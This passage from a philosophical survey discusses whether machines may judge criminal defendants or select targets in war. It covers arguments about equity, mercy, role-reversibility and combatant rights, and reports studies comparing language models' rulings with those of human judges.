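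In Sparrow's argument from convention, public opinion helps to make an act disrespectful. If everyone regards a gesture as an insult, then making it at someone is insulting, even if the gesture would otherwise be harmless. The argument therefore doesn't need people's revulsion to be evidence of a wrong that exists independently of that revulsion. This avoids Leveringhaus's warning, but it means the objection holds only while public opinion stays as it is.

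Sparrow notes that armies once considered legitimate some weapons that people now consider evil in themselves, and he compares the campaign against autonomous weapons to the earlier one against chemical weapons. Opinion could also change in the other direction. If soldiers on both sides came to regard autonomous weapons as they regard artillery, using one would no longer express contempt. The convention-based objection would then fail, but the argument that somebody must decide about each target would be unaffected.

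An army could bring about this change by using the weapons until people got used to them. The soldiers it killed in the meantime would still have had grounds for complaint, because the attacks expressed contempt by the standards they and their killers shared at the time.

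## Whether a machine may judge a defendant

A criminal court has to establish what happened, apply the law and choose a sentence within the range the law allows. It may also show mercy, and when it punishes someone it condemns what he did. In many countries a judge and a jury divide these tasks, and a state could likewise give some of them to a machine and keep the rest for people.

### Finding the facts and applying the law

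The robber either held up the shop or didn't, so accuracy matters a great deal, but most people wouldn't accept every accurate method of finding out. In a standard example from the philosophy of evidence, a blurred film shows twenty-five prisoners in a yard. Twenty-four attack a guard and one walks away, but nobody can tell which one. Each prisoner is 96 percent likely to have taken part, yet it seems wrong to convict one of them on this evidence alone, because none of it is about him in particular. A system that convicted the robber because men with his record usually turn out to be guilty would face the same objection. But its designers could confine it to evidence of what he did, such as his fingerprints on the till. Fact-finding therefore needs rules of evidence, which bind human jurors too, but it doesn't obviously need a moral agent.

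Applying the law is harder, because its wording often leaves questions open. In 1993 the US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a man who offered a gun in exchange for cocaine had "used" the gun in a drug crime. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought such questions require judging both an answer's fit, meaning how well it matches the existing statutes and cases, and its justification, meaning how good it is morally. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, suggests that AI may surpass people at judging fit but may never be able to judge justification, because moral judgment may require a first-person point of view that machines lack. Davis also says the two are hard to separate, since a judge needs some moral view even to decide how much the plain text should count. This objection resembles Véliz's and depends on similar claims about experience.

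Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that a machine would lack something even if it wrote exactly what a good judge would have written. Imagine a Martian who knows the position of every particle and the laws of physics, and uses them to predict the ink marks that the judge would have put on the page. Imagine also a "syntax monster" that predicts the same text from patterns in earlier documents and in the papers the parties filed. Both order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why he should pay, the Martian can only describe particles, and the monster can only describe how often some strings of letters accompany others. The argument is then:

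1. A valid judgment needs a normative rationale, meaning a basis that can explain why someone ought to do what the court orders.
2. Causes and correlations provide no such rationale.
3. AI systems reach their decisions only through causes and correlations.
4. So a machine's judgments are defective, even if they match a good judge's word for word.

The monster's judgment would contain reasons, because it reproduces the judge's whole text, including any passage about the promise Tom broke. The complaint must be that the promise was not the monster's own reason for ruling against him. That is true of the monster, which by stipulation can only predict, but it is less clearly true of a language model. Suppose a model would have ruled for Tom if he had promised nothing, and can defend giving the promise that weight when he objects. Patterns in text explain how the model learned to do this, but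 they don't show that the promise isn't its reason.

The thought experiment does show a weakness in any system that only forecasts what judges would do. The reasons for its judgments come from other people's thinking. If such a system replaced all of a country's judges, it would eventually be forecasting the views of people who had retired decades earlier.

### Equity

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are stated in general terms, so a law can go wrong in a particular case even though the lawmakers did their job properly. Equity, in his sense, means correcting the law by deciding the case as the lawmakers would have if they had known of it. The *Rhetoric* gives the example of a man who hits someone while wearing a ring. If the law punishes wounding with iron more severely, his ring makes him guilty under its wording, even though the lawmakers were thinking of weapons.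 Aristotle compared equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone.

The paralysed prisoner whom the release rule kept in prison needed equity. A machine could provide equity if it can notice a reason nobody foresaw, take it into account and revise its decision. Language models may be good at working out what lawmakers would have said about a new case. But somebody would have to authorise the machine to depart from the law's wording, and a state has good reason to hesitate, because it can check a ruling against the text of a statute much more easily than against what the legislature would have wanted.

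### The dispute over judicial empathy

Judges may need empathy to see that a law has failed to work as intended. In *Legality and Empathy* (1987), the law professor Lynne Henderson argued that the ideal of impersonal rule-following often prevents judges from understanding what their decisions do to people. She contrasted two US Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the justices took seriously how segregated schools made black children feel. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), they upheld Georgia's sodomy law against a gay man's challenge and showed little interest in what the law meant for gay people.

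Judicial empathy became a political issue in 2009, when President Barack Obama said he wanted a Supreme Court justice with empathy. Senator Jeff Sessions objected that empathy for one party is always prejudice against the other. Thomas Colby replied in *In Defense of Judicial Empathy* (2012) that a judge can empathise with both parties, and often has to in order to apply the law at all. Under many legal tests, judges must decide whether someone's conduct was reasonable or intrusive, which depends partly on how the people involved experienced it. In 2009, for example, the Supreme Court heard the case of Savana Redding, whose school had strip-searched her for painkillers when she was thirteen. One justice compared the search to changing for gym. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg remarked that her colleagues had never been thirteen-year-old girls, and the Court later held the search unconstitutional.

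The law professor Susan Bandes also defends empathy in judges, but distinguishes it from sympathy. A judge can understand how things look to a defendant and still rule against him. Like Bloom, she worries that empathy favours people who resemble us. In 1996 she argued against letting relatives of murder victims describe their loss to juries in death-penalty cases, partly because this could stop jurors from seeing the defendant as a human being.

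Sessions's objection is much stronger against sympathy than against the understanding that Colby and Bandes mean. But a judge can gain that understanding without having lived through what the litigant did. The men who ruled in Redding's favour had to learn what the search was like from her testimony and her lawyers, and a machine could learn from the same sources.

### The same appeal before judges and language models

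The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested how far sympathy influences real judges. They gave 31 US federal judges up to an hour to decide an appeal based on a case from the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was a general who had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether he could be guilty without having aimed his help specifically at the crimes. Some judges read a precedent that supported his conviction, and others read one that supported reversing it. The general was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His later conduct was meant to be irrelevant to the legal question.

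Spamann and Klöhn later gave the appeal to 91 law students. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 times for each combination of precedent and general. The table shows how many percentage points each factor changed the share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

| Who decided | Unsympathetic instead of sympathetic general | Precedent for reversal instead of conviction |
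|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | +35 | +15 |
| Law students | +1 | −32 |
| GPT-4o | −6 | −22 |

The general's character had a statistically significant effect on the judges but the precedent did not, while the reverse was true for GPT-4o. The difference was largest when the precedent supported convicting the remorseful Croat. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40 percent of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider sympathy too, it mentioned the general's work for reconciliation but dismissed it.

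Other models gave mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro followed the precedent and ignored the general's character. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic general, as did GPT-4.1 at one of two settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him at one setting. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed subtle cues because it read only summaries of the longest documents. But they report that it read the agreed facts and the parties' briefs in full, and these contained the details about the general's character.

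*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment about a car accident because a war crimes appeal is an unusual case. The jobs, personal circumstances and wealth of the two people varied, but the question was always whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas law would have limited the injured woman's damages for pain and similar harms to $250,000, while Nebraska law would have given her the full $750,000. GPT-5 chose the law that the experimenters considered correct in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so only 52 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, but Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored only 50 percent.

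Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. But the judges applied the limit on damages in 31 percent of cases, though the law supposedly required it in 46 percent. They may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation, whoever she was. Some may not have made a mistake. In half the cases, they had to apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute, and Posner and Saran doubt that this phrase allows only one answer. One judge had at least a respectable argument for choosing Kansas, since the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there.

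### Whether a judge should be indifferent to sympathy

Posner and Saran argue against concluding that GPT-4o was the better judge, because it decided much as the students did and few people think students make better judges than experienced professionals. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students can be worse judges overall and still be better at one part of the job, just as a new driver may keep to the speed limit more consistently than a taxi driver who is safer in other ways.

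Indifference to the general's character seems to be a merit when deciding guilt. If two generals gave the same help with the same knowledge, it would be unfair to convict only the one who was rude to the court. Sentencing is different, because many legal systems let a court take remorse into account. In those systems, a machine that ignored the robber's remorse when setting his prison term would overlook something the law makes relevant. We can't infer from the appeal how language models sentence, and GPT-4o may have dismissed the general's remorse because it was irrelevant to the legal question.

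The harder problem is what a judge should do when the law is unjust. In eighteenth-century England, a person could be hanged for stealing goods worth forty shillings from a house. Juries often valued the goods at thirty-nine shillings, whatever they were worth, and the jurist William Blackstone called this "pious perjury". A perfectly accurate fact-finder would have condemned those thieves to death. Legal realists, who think judges do and sometimes should look beyond formal rules, can cite such cases to defend human departures from the law.

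But this kind of leniency is unreliable, since a thief whom the jurors disliked could still hang for the same offence. It is also hard to review when those who grant it conceal their reasons. A legislature that installed an accurate machine would have to change its cruel laws openly. That would be better in the long run, but not for anyone convicted before the change. A state that delegates sentencing therefore needs some open way to stop an unjust sentence.

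### Judges who could stand in the dock

Another objection concerns the judge's position instead of her feelings. A juror may look at the accused and think that she could have ended up in his place. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, take the jury as their main example of role-reversibility, the condition that those who judge could themselves be judged in the same way. Their argument is meant to hold even if machines judge better than people:

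1. In a democracy, people govern themselves as equals, and judging one another is part of this.
2. A judgment is an exercise of self-rule only if there is a meaningful sense in which the judge and the defendant could change places.
3. A machine cannot be a defendant.
4. So delegating judgment to a machine violates democratic equality.

They accept that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

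Some human judges also seem to fail the test. A citizen may try a foreigner for entering the country illegally, a crime she could not commit because she has a right to enter. In England only a mother can commit the offence of infanticide, but men may try her for it. If role-reversibility requires that the judge could face the same charge, it would disqualify these judges. If it requires only that the judge could face some charge in some court, they pass and the machine fails. But it doesn't help the foreigner that the judge could go to prison for a different crime, such as tax fraud.

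The looser condition still has some appeal. If a king tries his subjects but no court can try him, they can complain that he stands above them, even if his judgments are fair. The machine differs from the king because it has no rank to defend and gains nothing from punishing defendants. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One such end could be to stop powerful people from imposing burdens they will never bear. A state could pursue this by making sure that the system also tries ministers, judges and the engineers who maintain it.

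This reply assumes that role-reversibility matters only for what it achieves, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it also matters in itself. They would then have to explain who is placed above the defendant when a machine judges. If officials could adjust the system and exempt themselves, it would be the officials, but the inequality would be between them and everyone else. If nobody could, it is harder to identify any inequality.

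### Mercy

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) defend role-reversibility by arguing that it makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

Mercy means giving someone a lighter penalty than he deserves. Equity is different, because the man with the ring never deserved the heavier penalty for using a weapon. Suppose the robber deserves seven years and the judge gives him five because his brother, who has dementia, depends on him. Unless the law already requires courts to reduce sentences for this reason, she has shown him mercy, since his brother's need doesn't make the robbery less serious. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy doubted that judges should do this. A creditor who forgives a debt gives up something of his own, but a judge who departs from a just sentence seems to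 neglect a duty she owes to the public.

One argument against automating mercy starts from the idea that nobody has a right to it. If a program took two years off the sentence of every robber with a dependent relative, such robbers could demand the reduction as a legal right. If the program reduced sentences at random, there would be no reason for any particular reduction. A merciful judge seems to have a reason to be lenient, but she could refuse without wronging the robber.

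Yet people sometimes show mercy by applying a rule. On his first full day in office in 1977, President Jimmy Carter pardoned people who had evaded the draft during the Vietnam War. He didn't consider each man's story. A computer could have gone through the records and printed the certificates, and the mercy would still have been Carter's. At most, the argument shows that a machine cannot itself decide to be merciful.

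That would not rule out machine sentencing if a person could still reduce the sentence afterwards, as presidents and governors do when they grant pardons. But a judge meets each defendant, whereas a governor with thousands of petitions may never read the robber's. To preserve much mercy, a state would need to give officials enough time to consider individual cases.

### Punishment as censure

A parking fine and a criminal fine may cost the same, but only the criminal fine marks someone as a wrongdoer. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from a penalty by expressing condemnation. Antony Duff developed a fuller theory in *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), in which punishment is a message of censure from a political community to one of its members. The community treats the offender as someone who can understand and answer the message, and hopes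 that he will repent, make amends and reconcile with the people he wronged. The length of a prison term is part of the message, since twelve years condemns a robbery more strongly than three.

A machine could deliver such a message, but it is less clear whether it could decide what the message should be. Suppose a man who has insulted his sister tells an app to write her an apology and send it without showing it to him. The wording may be perfect, but he has barely apologised, because he hasn't thought about what he did. Likewise, if a machine sets the robber's term and nobody reviews it, it isn't clear that anyone in the community has judged the robbery serious enough for seven years.

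Communities can condemn conduct in advance, though. A school that expels anyone who sells drugs on its grounds condemns every pupil who does so, including future pupils. In our case, the legislature has condemned armed robbery, and a jury has found that this man committed it. The community has therefore censured him before the machine does anything. But no person has judged how bad his robbery was compared with others. Duff's theory supports a real objection to letting the machine decide this, but someone who thinks prison is only for deterring crime or protecting the public has no reason to accept it.

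Duff also thinks that those who call an offender to account must be prepared to answer for how they have treated him. If the state left the robber without schooling or protection as a child, it may lack the standing to condemn him until it admits this. Requiring the community to answer for its conduct is more plausible than requiring that the judge could have committed the same crime. A state could meet this requirement while using a machine, as long as it gave the robber somewhere to press his complaint.

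### Learning to see people better

Judges apply existing moral standards and sometimes help to improve them. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch to argue that modern law should help people to see each other justly. By moral perception, van Grunsven means recognising someone as a person with a rich inner life that matters. We do this easily with a shivering child, but people have often failed to do it with autistic people because they took their gestures to be meaningless. Progress means learning to see such people more accurately.

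Van Grunsven thinks legal AI threatens this progress in several ways. When courts replace hearings with automated procedures, judges have fewer chances to meet a person who doesn't fit the category on the form. Systems that work from measurable data may leave out whatever is hard to measure. And a system that learns from past rulings may keep applying the values behind them indefinitely, whereas judges change their minds, and younger judges with different views eventually replace them.

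Judges also have a long record of failing to see people properly, as van Grunsven acknowledges. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, but employers won 92 percent of the cases under it in its first ten years. Many of those claims may have been weak, so the figure doesn't prove bias by itself. Still, an encounter in court helps only if the judge is willing to learn from it. The objection about measurable data is also weaker against language models, which can read a defendant's account of his life in his own words.

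The worry about frozen values is more serious because it calls into question our assumption that the machine makes fewer mistakes. If a mistake is a departure from what good judges currently think, a very accurate machine installed in 1950 would have consistently sent gay men to prison. It would not have done so if a mistake is a departure from what is actually right, but then nobody in 1950 could have confirmed its accuracy by comparing it with respected judges. In practice, developers can test a sentencing system mostly against judgments people already trust. A state that used one would therefore need people who kept questioning those judgments, and it might struggle to find them if nobody had practised judging for a generation.

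### How fair people find a machine court

People who regard a court as fair are more likely to obey it, so public opinion matters even if it doesn't settle what is fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments in which Americans read about a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a criminal sentence. They varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the basis for the decision. Participants thought human judges were fairer, but a hearing raised ratings of both. An algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision could seem as fair as a human who offered neither.

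The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that parties to a case take part in the decision by presenting evidence and arguments. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, this participation is a sham. The study's participants evidently did not regard it as one. Their preference for human judges also had more to do with how accurate and thorough they expected the judge to be than with whether the judge would understand the parties or let them speak. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that proof that machines were more accurate would remove much of the preference.

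According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng found a general aversion to AI judges, though members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did. People who expect prejudice from human judges have reason to be more open to an alternative.

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people rated AI judges' decisions as less fair than human judges' decisions, both in procedure and in how they treated the parties, but rated joint decisions by a human and an AI much like human ones. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to assess decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, the difference in perceived fairness disappeared,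 even if the human barely looked at the recommendation. The difference disappeared completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a judge's signature makes a flawed system look legitimate.

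## Whether a machine may decide to kill in war

A court may imprison the robber only because he has done something wrong, but an army may kill the five soldiers even if none of them has. The traditional explanation is that soldiers on both sides have taken on a role that gives them the same permission to kill enemy soldiers and the same liability to attack, whether or not their country was right to go to war. Philosophers call this the moral equality of combatants. The permission is limited by the principles of distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires soldiers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with its military advantage. For example, a gunner who may shell a tank beside an empty barn probably may not shell it if it is beside a full school.

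Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that applying these rules requires value judgements, which humans must make. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), armies already use autonomous weapons, but mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that these constraints are loosening. Weapons that target people raise a further problem, because they could follow both rules and still kill someone a human soldier would have spared.

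### The man holding up his trousers

In *Looking back on the Spanish war*, Orwell (1943) describes how he and another man crept out one morning to shoot at Franco's soldiers in the trenches outside Huesca. When Republican planes flew over, a soldier jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He had come to shoot at fascists, he wrote, but "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'". With his trousers in his hands, the soldier looked to Orwell like another human being much like himself.

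The traditional rules allowed Orwell to shoot him. The Argument from Human Agency, which Leveringhaus developed, is about the freedom not to shoot in such cases:

1. It can be permissible to kill an enemy soldier and still be better not to.
2. A soldier who is about to fire can change his mind, for instance out of pity or mercy.
3. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a target, it will attack, and nobody can revise the decision.
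4. So an army loses something of moral value when it replaces the soldier with the weapon.

In an earlier article for the ICRC's blog, *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict* (2017), Leveringhaus argued that people should be able to change their minds about killing someone, even when the target is lawful, because the decision is one of the gravest that anyone can make. Leveringhaus still thinks that killing is sometimes required, and that it is wrong not to shoot a hostage-taker who is threatening a small child.

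This argument applies even if the machine is more accurate. The man with the trousers was neither a civilian nor trying to surrender, so a weapon that never made a mistake could still have shot him.

Orwell's motives were more mixed than the story suggests, and the trousers were only part of the reason he didn't shoot. He admits that he was a poor shot, unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards, and that he was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench. He adds that the incident demonstrates "nothing very much", because such things happen all the time in war. His mixed motives don't undermine the argument, which requires only that a soldier can hold his fire out of fellow feeling and that this is sometimes the better choice.

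Premise 3 may not hold for every machine. A weapon that could take up a new reason could also break off an attack because of it. Armies may not want weapons that let lawful targets go, but they don't want soldiers to do so either. If engineers built a weapon that would also have spared Orwell's man, Leveringhaus would have to say that sparing him is worth more when a person does it. That is plausible if mercy matters as an expression of fellow feeling, but not if it matters only because it saves lives.

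### What can outweigh the loss of mercy

Leveringhaus considers three challenges, one of which is that combatants have no claim not to be killed, so it is unclear why anyone should spare them. Leveringhaus answers that morality involves more than rights. A restaurant has a right to charge a customer who had a heart attack during the main course, but it would be better not to. Likewise, a soldier who would wrong nobody by firing can still have a good reason not to fire.

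Another objection is that high-altitude bombing already makes it hard to revise a decision to kill, so the argument comes too late. Leveringhaus replies that a bomber pilot must still decide whether to press the button, whereas nobody has such a decision left to make after launching an autonomous weapon. But the pilot can't call back a falling bomb, so the difference is how long before the death a human makes the last choice. That is under a minute for the bomb and perhaps a week for a drone that hunts soldiers across a province. By this measure, an autonomous weapon that strikes seconds after someone activates it is no worse than a shell, and a landmine that kills someone twenty years later is far worse than either. Leveringhaus accepts that the argument makes many established weapons look more problematic than people usually think.

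The third challenge is that sparing lawful targets is not a duty, so other benefits can outweigh the loss of mercy. Suppose human soldiers would spare five of a hundred enemy soldiers out of mercy but kill twenty civilians by mistake, while autonomous weapons would kill all hundred enemy soldiers but only five civilians. The human soldiers would kill 115 people and the weapons 105, and the human soldiers would kill fifteen more civilians, whom nobody was allowed to target.

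Leveringhaus accepts that such gains could justify using the weapons. The argument requires only that the humanitarian gains be large and that those who favour the weapons prove them, without specifying how large the gains must be. *Bez prawa do litości* (Polish for "no right to mercy", 2020) reaches a similar conclusion. It reviews several dignity-based objections to autonomous weapons and finds that only the one about mercy is both valid and distinct from other kinds of argument, but that it is too weak to justify a global ban.

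### Rights that soldiers give up only to each other

Skerker and colleagues make the stronger argument that autonomous weapons violate the rights of the soldiers they kill. They start with an account of why soldiers may kill each other at all. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries, and this involves giving up certain claims against the people who work for them. For example, a foreign policeman who properly orders a tourist to leave a building does not wrong her. Similarly, a volunteer soldier gives up his claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who keep the rules of war, and in return he may attack them. He never expressly agrees to this exchange, which is a model of what his role involves. He keeps his claim against ordinary civilians, so a civilian who shot him would wrong him if he had kept the rules himself.

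The argument about machines is then:

1. A soldier gives up his right not to be attacked only to enemies who can bear duties.
2. Only a being that can appreciate the value of human life can bear the relevant duties.
3. A machine cannot appreciate the value of human life.
4. So soldiers have not given up this right to machines.
5. An officer who may attack enemy soldiers cannot pass this permission on to something that could not hold it.
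6. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers violates their rights.

Two examples support premise 5. A client who lets her accountant read her financial records has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot give his seven-year-old daughter his authority to negotiate a deal. The other firm could have kept the records confidential, but the client never gave it permission. The daughter couldn't take on the responsibility, so she is more like the weapon than the firm is. But we object to her partly because she would negotiate badly, and we have assumed that the weapon is good at its job. The accountant may, however, enter the records in a spreadsheet without asking, because a spreadsheet is only a tool. So premise 5 rules out the weapon only if the weapon is more than a tool.

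Skerker and colleagues list ten conditions for bearing duties. Five concern the capacity for responsibility and five concern moral maturity.

| Capacity for responsibility | Moral maturity |
|---|---|
| Acts voluntarily and intentionally | Largely controls her impulses |
| Is physically free to act or refrain | Has morally significant interests |
| Has a basic understanding of how her acts affect people and things | Appreciates the rights and duties that bear on her own and others' interests |
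| Can form an intention and carry it out | Can judge when her duties require her to restrain her own interests |
| Can form intentions in response to reasons | Can weigh whether to use a right when she has no duty to hold back |

The last condition is the closest to mercy. A landlord entitled to evict a tenant for unpaid rent might wait because the tenant has fallen seriously ill. The language-model agent that suggested a payment plan for a tenant in hospital seemed to weigh the same consideration, though only the landlord had the right to evict.

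Skerker and colleagues grant that a future weapon might act just as a responsible agent would. They still think it could not appreciate the value of human life, because they think this requires a sense of one's own mortality and the experience of caring about one's own projects, choosing them over others and feeling pain when they fail. Someone who knows how much her own life matters to her can recognise that a stranger's life matters as much to him. On this view, a machine is worse placed than a sociopath, who at least values his own life. This resembles Véliz's claim about pain, and Semler's reply applies here too.

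### Whether the officer can keep the permission

Skerker and colleagues have to explain why a missile is acceptable when an autonomous weapon is not. They say that a submarine officer who fires a missile chooses the target himself, which he has permission to do, and can think about what the missile will do to the people there. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets.

Skerker and colleagues consider an objection posed as a dilemma. If the weapon is simple, the officer does the killing, and enemy soldiers have ceded their right to him. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war, it may be a moral agent, and soldiers could cede their right to it directly. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons, but reply that a sophisticated weapon might follow the rules better than soldiers simply because it makes fewer empirical and practical mistakes, which doesn't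 require moral agency.

That leaves weapons that make too many choices to be tools but understand too little to be moral agents. Dogs are similar, and Skerker and colleagues accept that an army of trained dogs would wrong the soldiers it attacked. But suppose a sentry releases guard dogs on commandos who have broken into his base, and the dogs choose whom to bite. The commandos might complain that the dogs are cruel, but it would be odd to complain that the dogs cannot bear duties.

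The argument also depends on the moral equality of combatants, which is contested. Jeff McMahan and other critics hold that soldiers who join an unjust invasion become liable to attack, while those who defend their country against it do not. If so, an invader loses his right not to be attacked because of what he is doing, not because he has given it up to a particular kind of enemy. It is then unclear why he would keep that right against a machine. The defenders still have theirs, so an invader who attacks them wrongs them whether he uses a machine or a rifle.

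Skerker and colleagues say they don't have to prove the doctrine, because they want to explain why many people find these weapons repellent. People who believe the doctrine may feel this way even if it is false. But explaining a feeling does not show that it is justified. Their account also covers only volunteers. If the five soldiers are conscripts, it doesn't yet explain why anyone may shoot them, with or without a machine.

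Skerker and colleagues think the rules soldiers accept should balance each army's goals against the suffering of its enemies. Even a soldier who chose rules on this basis would have a reason to allow accurate autonomous weapons, since they would be less likely to shoot him while he was surrendering. He could give enemy officers permission to use these weapons, as he already does with artillery, without giving any permission to the machine, which cannot hold one.

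The arrangement might also work with a machine that only behaves like a responsible agent. Each soldier needs his enemies to keep the rules, and a machine could keep them more reliably than many people. Skerker and colleagues could reply that each soldier also accepts the risk of attack in return, whereas a machine has no life to risk. But the officer who sends the machine does risk his life, because enemy soldiers may kill him.

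Brand (2023) argues in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war* that no technical progress could remove this lack of reciprocity. A civilian can demand that a soldier spare her, but she must accept that he could demand the same of her if they changed places. A machine could never change places with her, because it is not concerned with its mortality as people are. Brand concludes that using autonomous weapons is always wrong. The objection resembles the one about role-reversibility in court, but here too the officer who activates the machine could change places with the civilian. People also have duties to infants, who cannot yet owe anybody anything, so not every duty requires that both sides could make the same demand.

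### Soldiers who are afraid and angry

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could behave better than soldiers because fear and anger drive people to commit atrocities. A soldier who has just watched a friend die may take revenge on the next villager he meets. Engineers can build a robot without such emotions. The robot also does not have to protect itself, so it can wait to see whether a man is reaching for a gun or for his identity papers.

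Arkin relies on a survey of American troops in Iraq, which covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* gives the main results. Ten percent said they had mistreated noncombatants or unnecessarily damaged property. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third of the troops thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

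These figures seriously undermine the assumption that soldiers can be trusted because they are human. But they don't measure atrocities. The 10 percent includes soldiers who broke a door unnecessarily as well as those who beat a prisoner, and it may leave out some who didn't admit what they did. The other figures are about attitudes. The Christian Science Monitor also cites reporting that long and repeated tours increased anger and made troops more likely to lash out at civilians. If so, an army could reduce the abuse without using robots, by sending its soldiers home sooner.

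Some advocates of autonomous weapons only require them to do as well as people. An article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (2022), argues that a state must use them if they follow the laws of war as well as remotely piloted drones do on average, because fewer people would then suffer psychologically from killing or become culpable for it.

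Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that such comparisons often set real soldiers against imaginary machines. They criticise Heller for citing a success rate of nearly 95 percent at detecting weapons, a figure from a company's promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. A battlefield has smoke, camouflage and people trying to deceive the system. Their objection is a good reason to doubt particular claims about accuracy, but it doesn't affect what would follow if a machine really were more accurate.

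### How often compassion stops a killing

Heller doubts that armies would lose much compassion by using machines. A crew that drops bombs from 25,000 feet, or fires a rocket at a target fifty miles away, never sees anyone to pity. Compassion also can't stop a soldier from killing a civilian he has mistaken for a fighter. Heller cites one estimate that such mistakes caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that they caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. People also kill civilians on purpose, and Heller cites a list of twenty conflicts that each involve more than a thousand such killings a year.

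Heller reports that nearly 90 percent of soldiers will kill lawful targets in combat. The figure comes second-hand from statistics on how many American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy, not how many killed someone. People who think soldiers are reluctant to kill often cite the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that no more than a quarter of American riflemen in the Second World War fired in combat. Later historians have questioned whether he had the data to support this.

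Even accurate figures would not show how often soldiers held their fire out of compassion. A soldier may also hold his fire because he is frightened, can't see anyone or doesn't want to reveal his position. A survey would have counted Orwell among those who did not fire, although by his own account he was thinking mostly about getting away.

Mercy can also get people killed. At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. They argued about whether to shoot him, then scared him off. Walzer discusses him as an example of a "naked soldier", one who is defenceless and poses no threat at that moment. But the soldiers' sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that he might have gone on to murder prisoners, and that an army defending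 its country could lose the war if its soldiers spared too many of the enemy.

These are good reasons not to show mercy to everyone, but Leveringhaus never recommended doing so. The soldiers at Anzio could weigh the danger against what they saw, and a different group might reasonably have fired. Leveringhaus claims that someone should have been able to choose whether to fire. But if such choices rarely save anyone, it is harder to believe that preserving them could justify many more civilian deaths.

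### Killing without anger

Arkin's argument assumes that soldiers do their worst when emotional. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that people have also committed some of the worst atrocities coldly and systematically. They quote the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who wrote that cold violence "should disturb us far more than the beast of rage in man".

The psychologist Herbert Kelman described three processes that weaken people's resistance to killing. Authorisation lets them leave the moral question to whoever gave the order. Routinisation breaks the killing into small tasks, so each person thinks about doing their task well rather than about its purpose. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem less than human.

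During the Vietnam War, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy bodies, which rewarded units for killing as many suspected enemies as possible. Soldiers came to regard anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the later American drone programme, whose standards for choosing targets loosened as strikes became routine. Barack Obama said the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had to remind everyone involved that it was not target practice.

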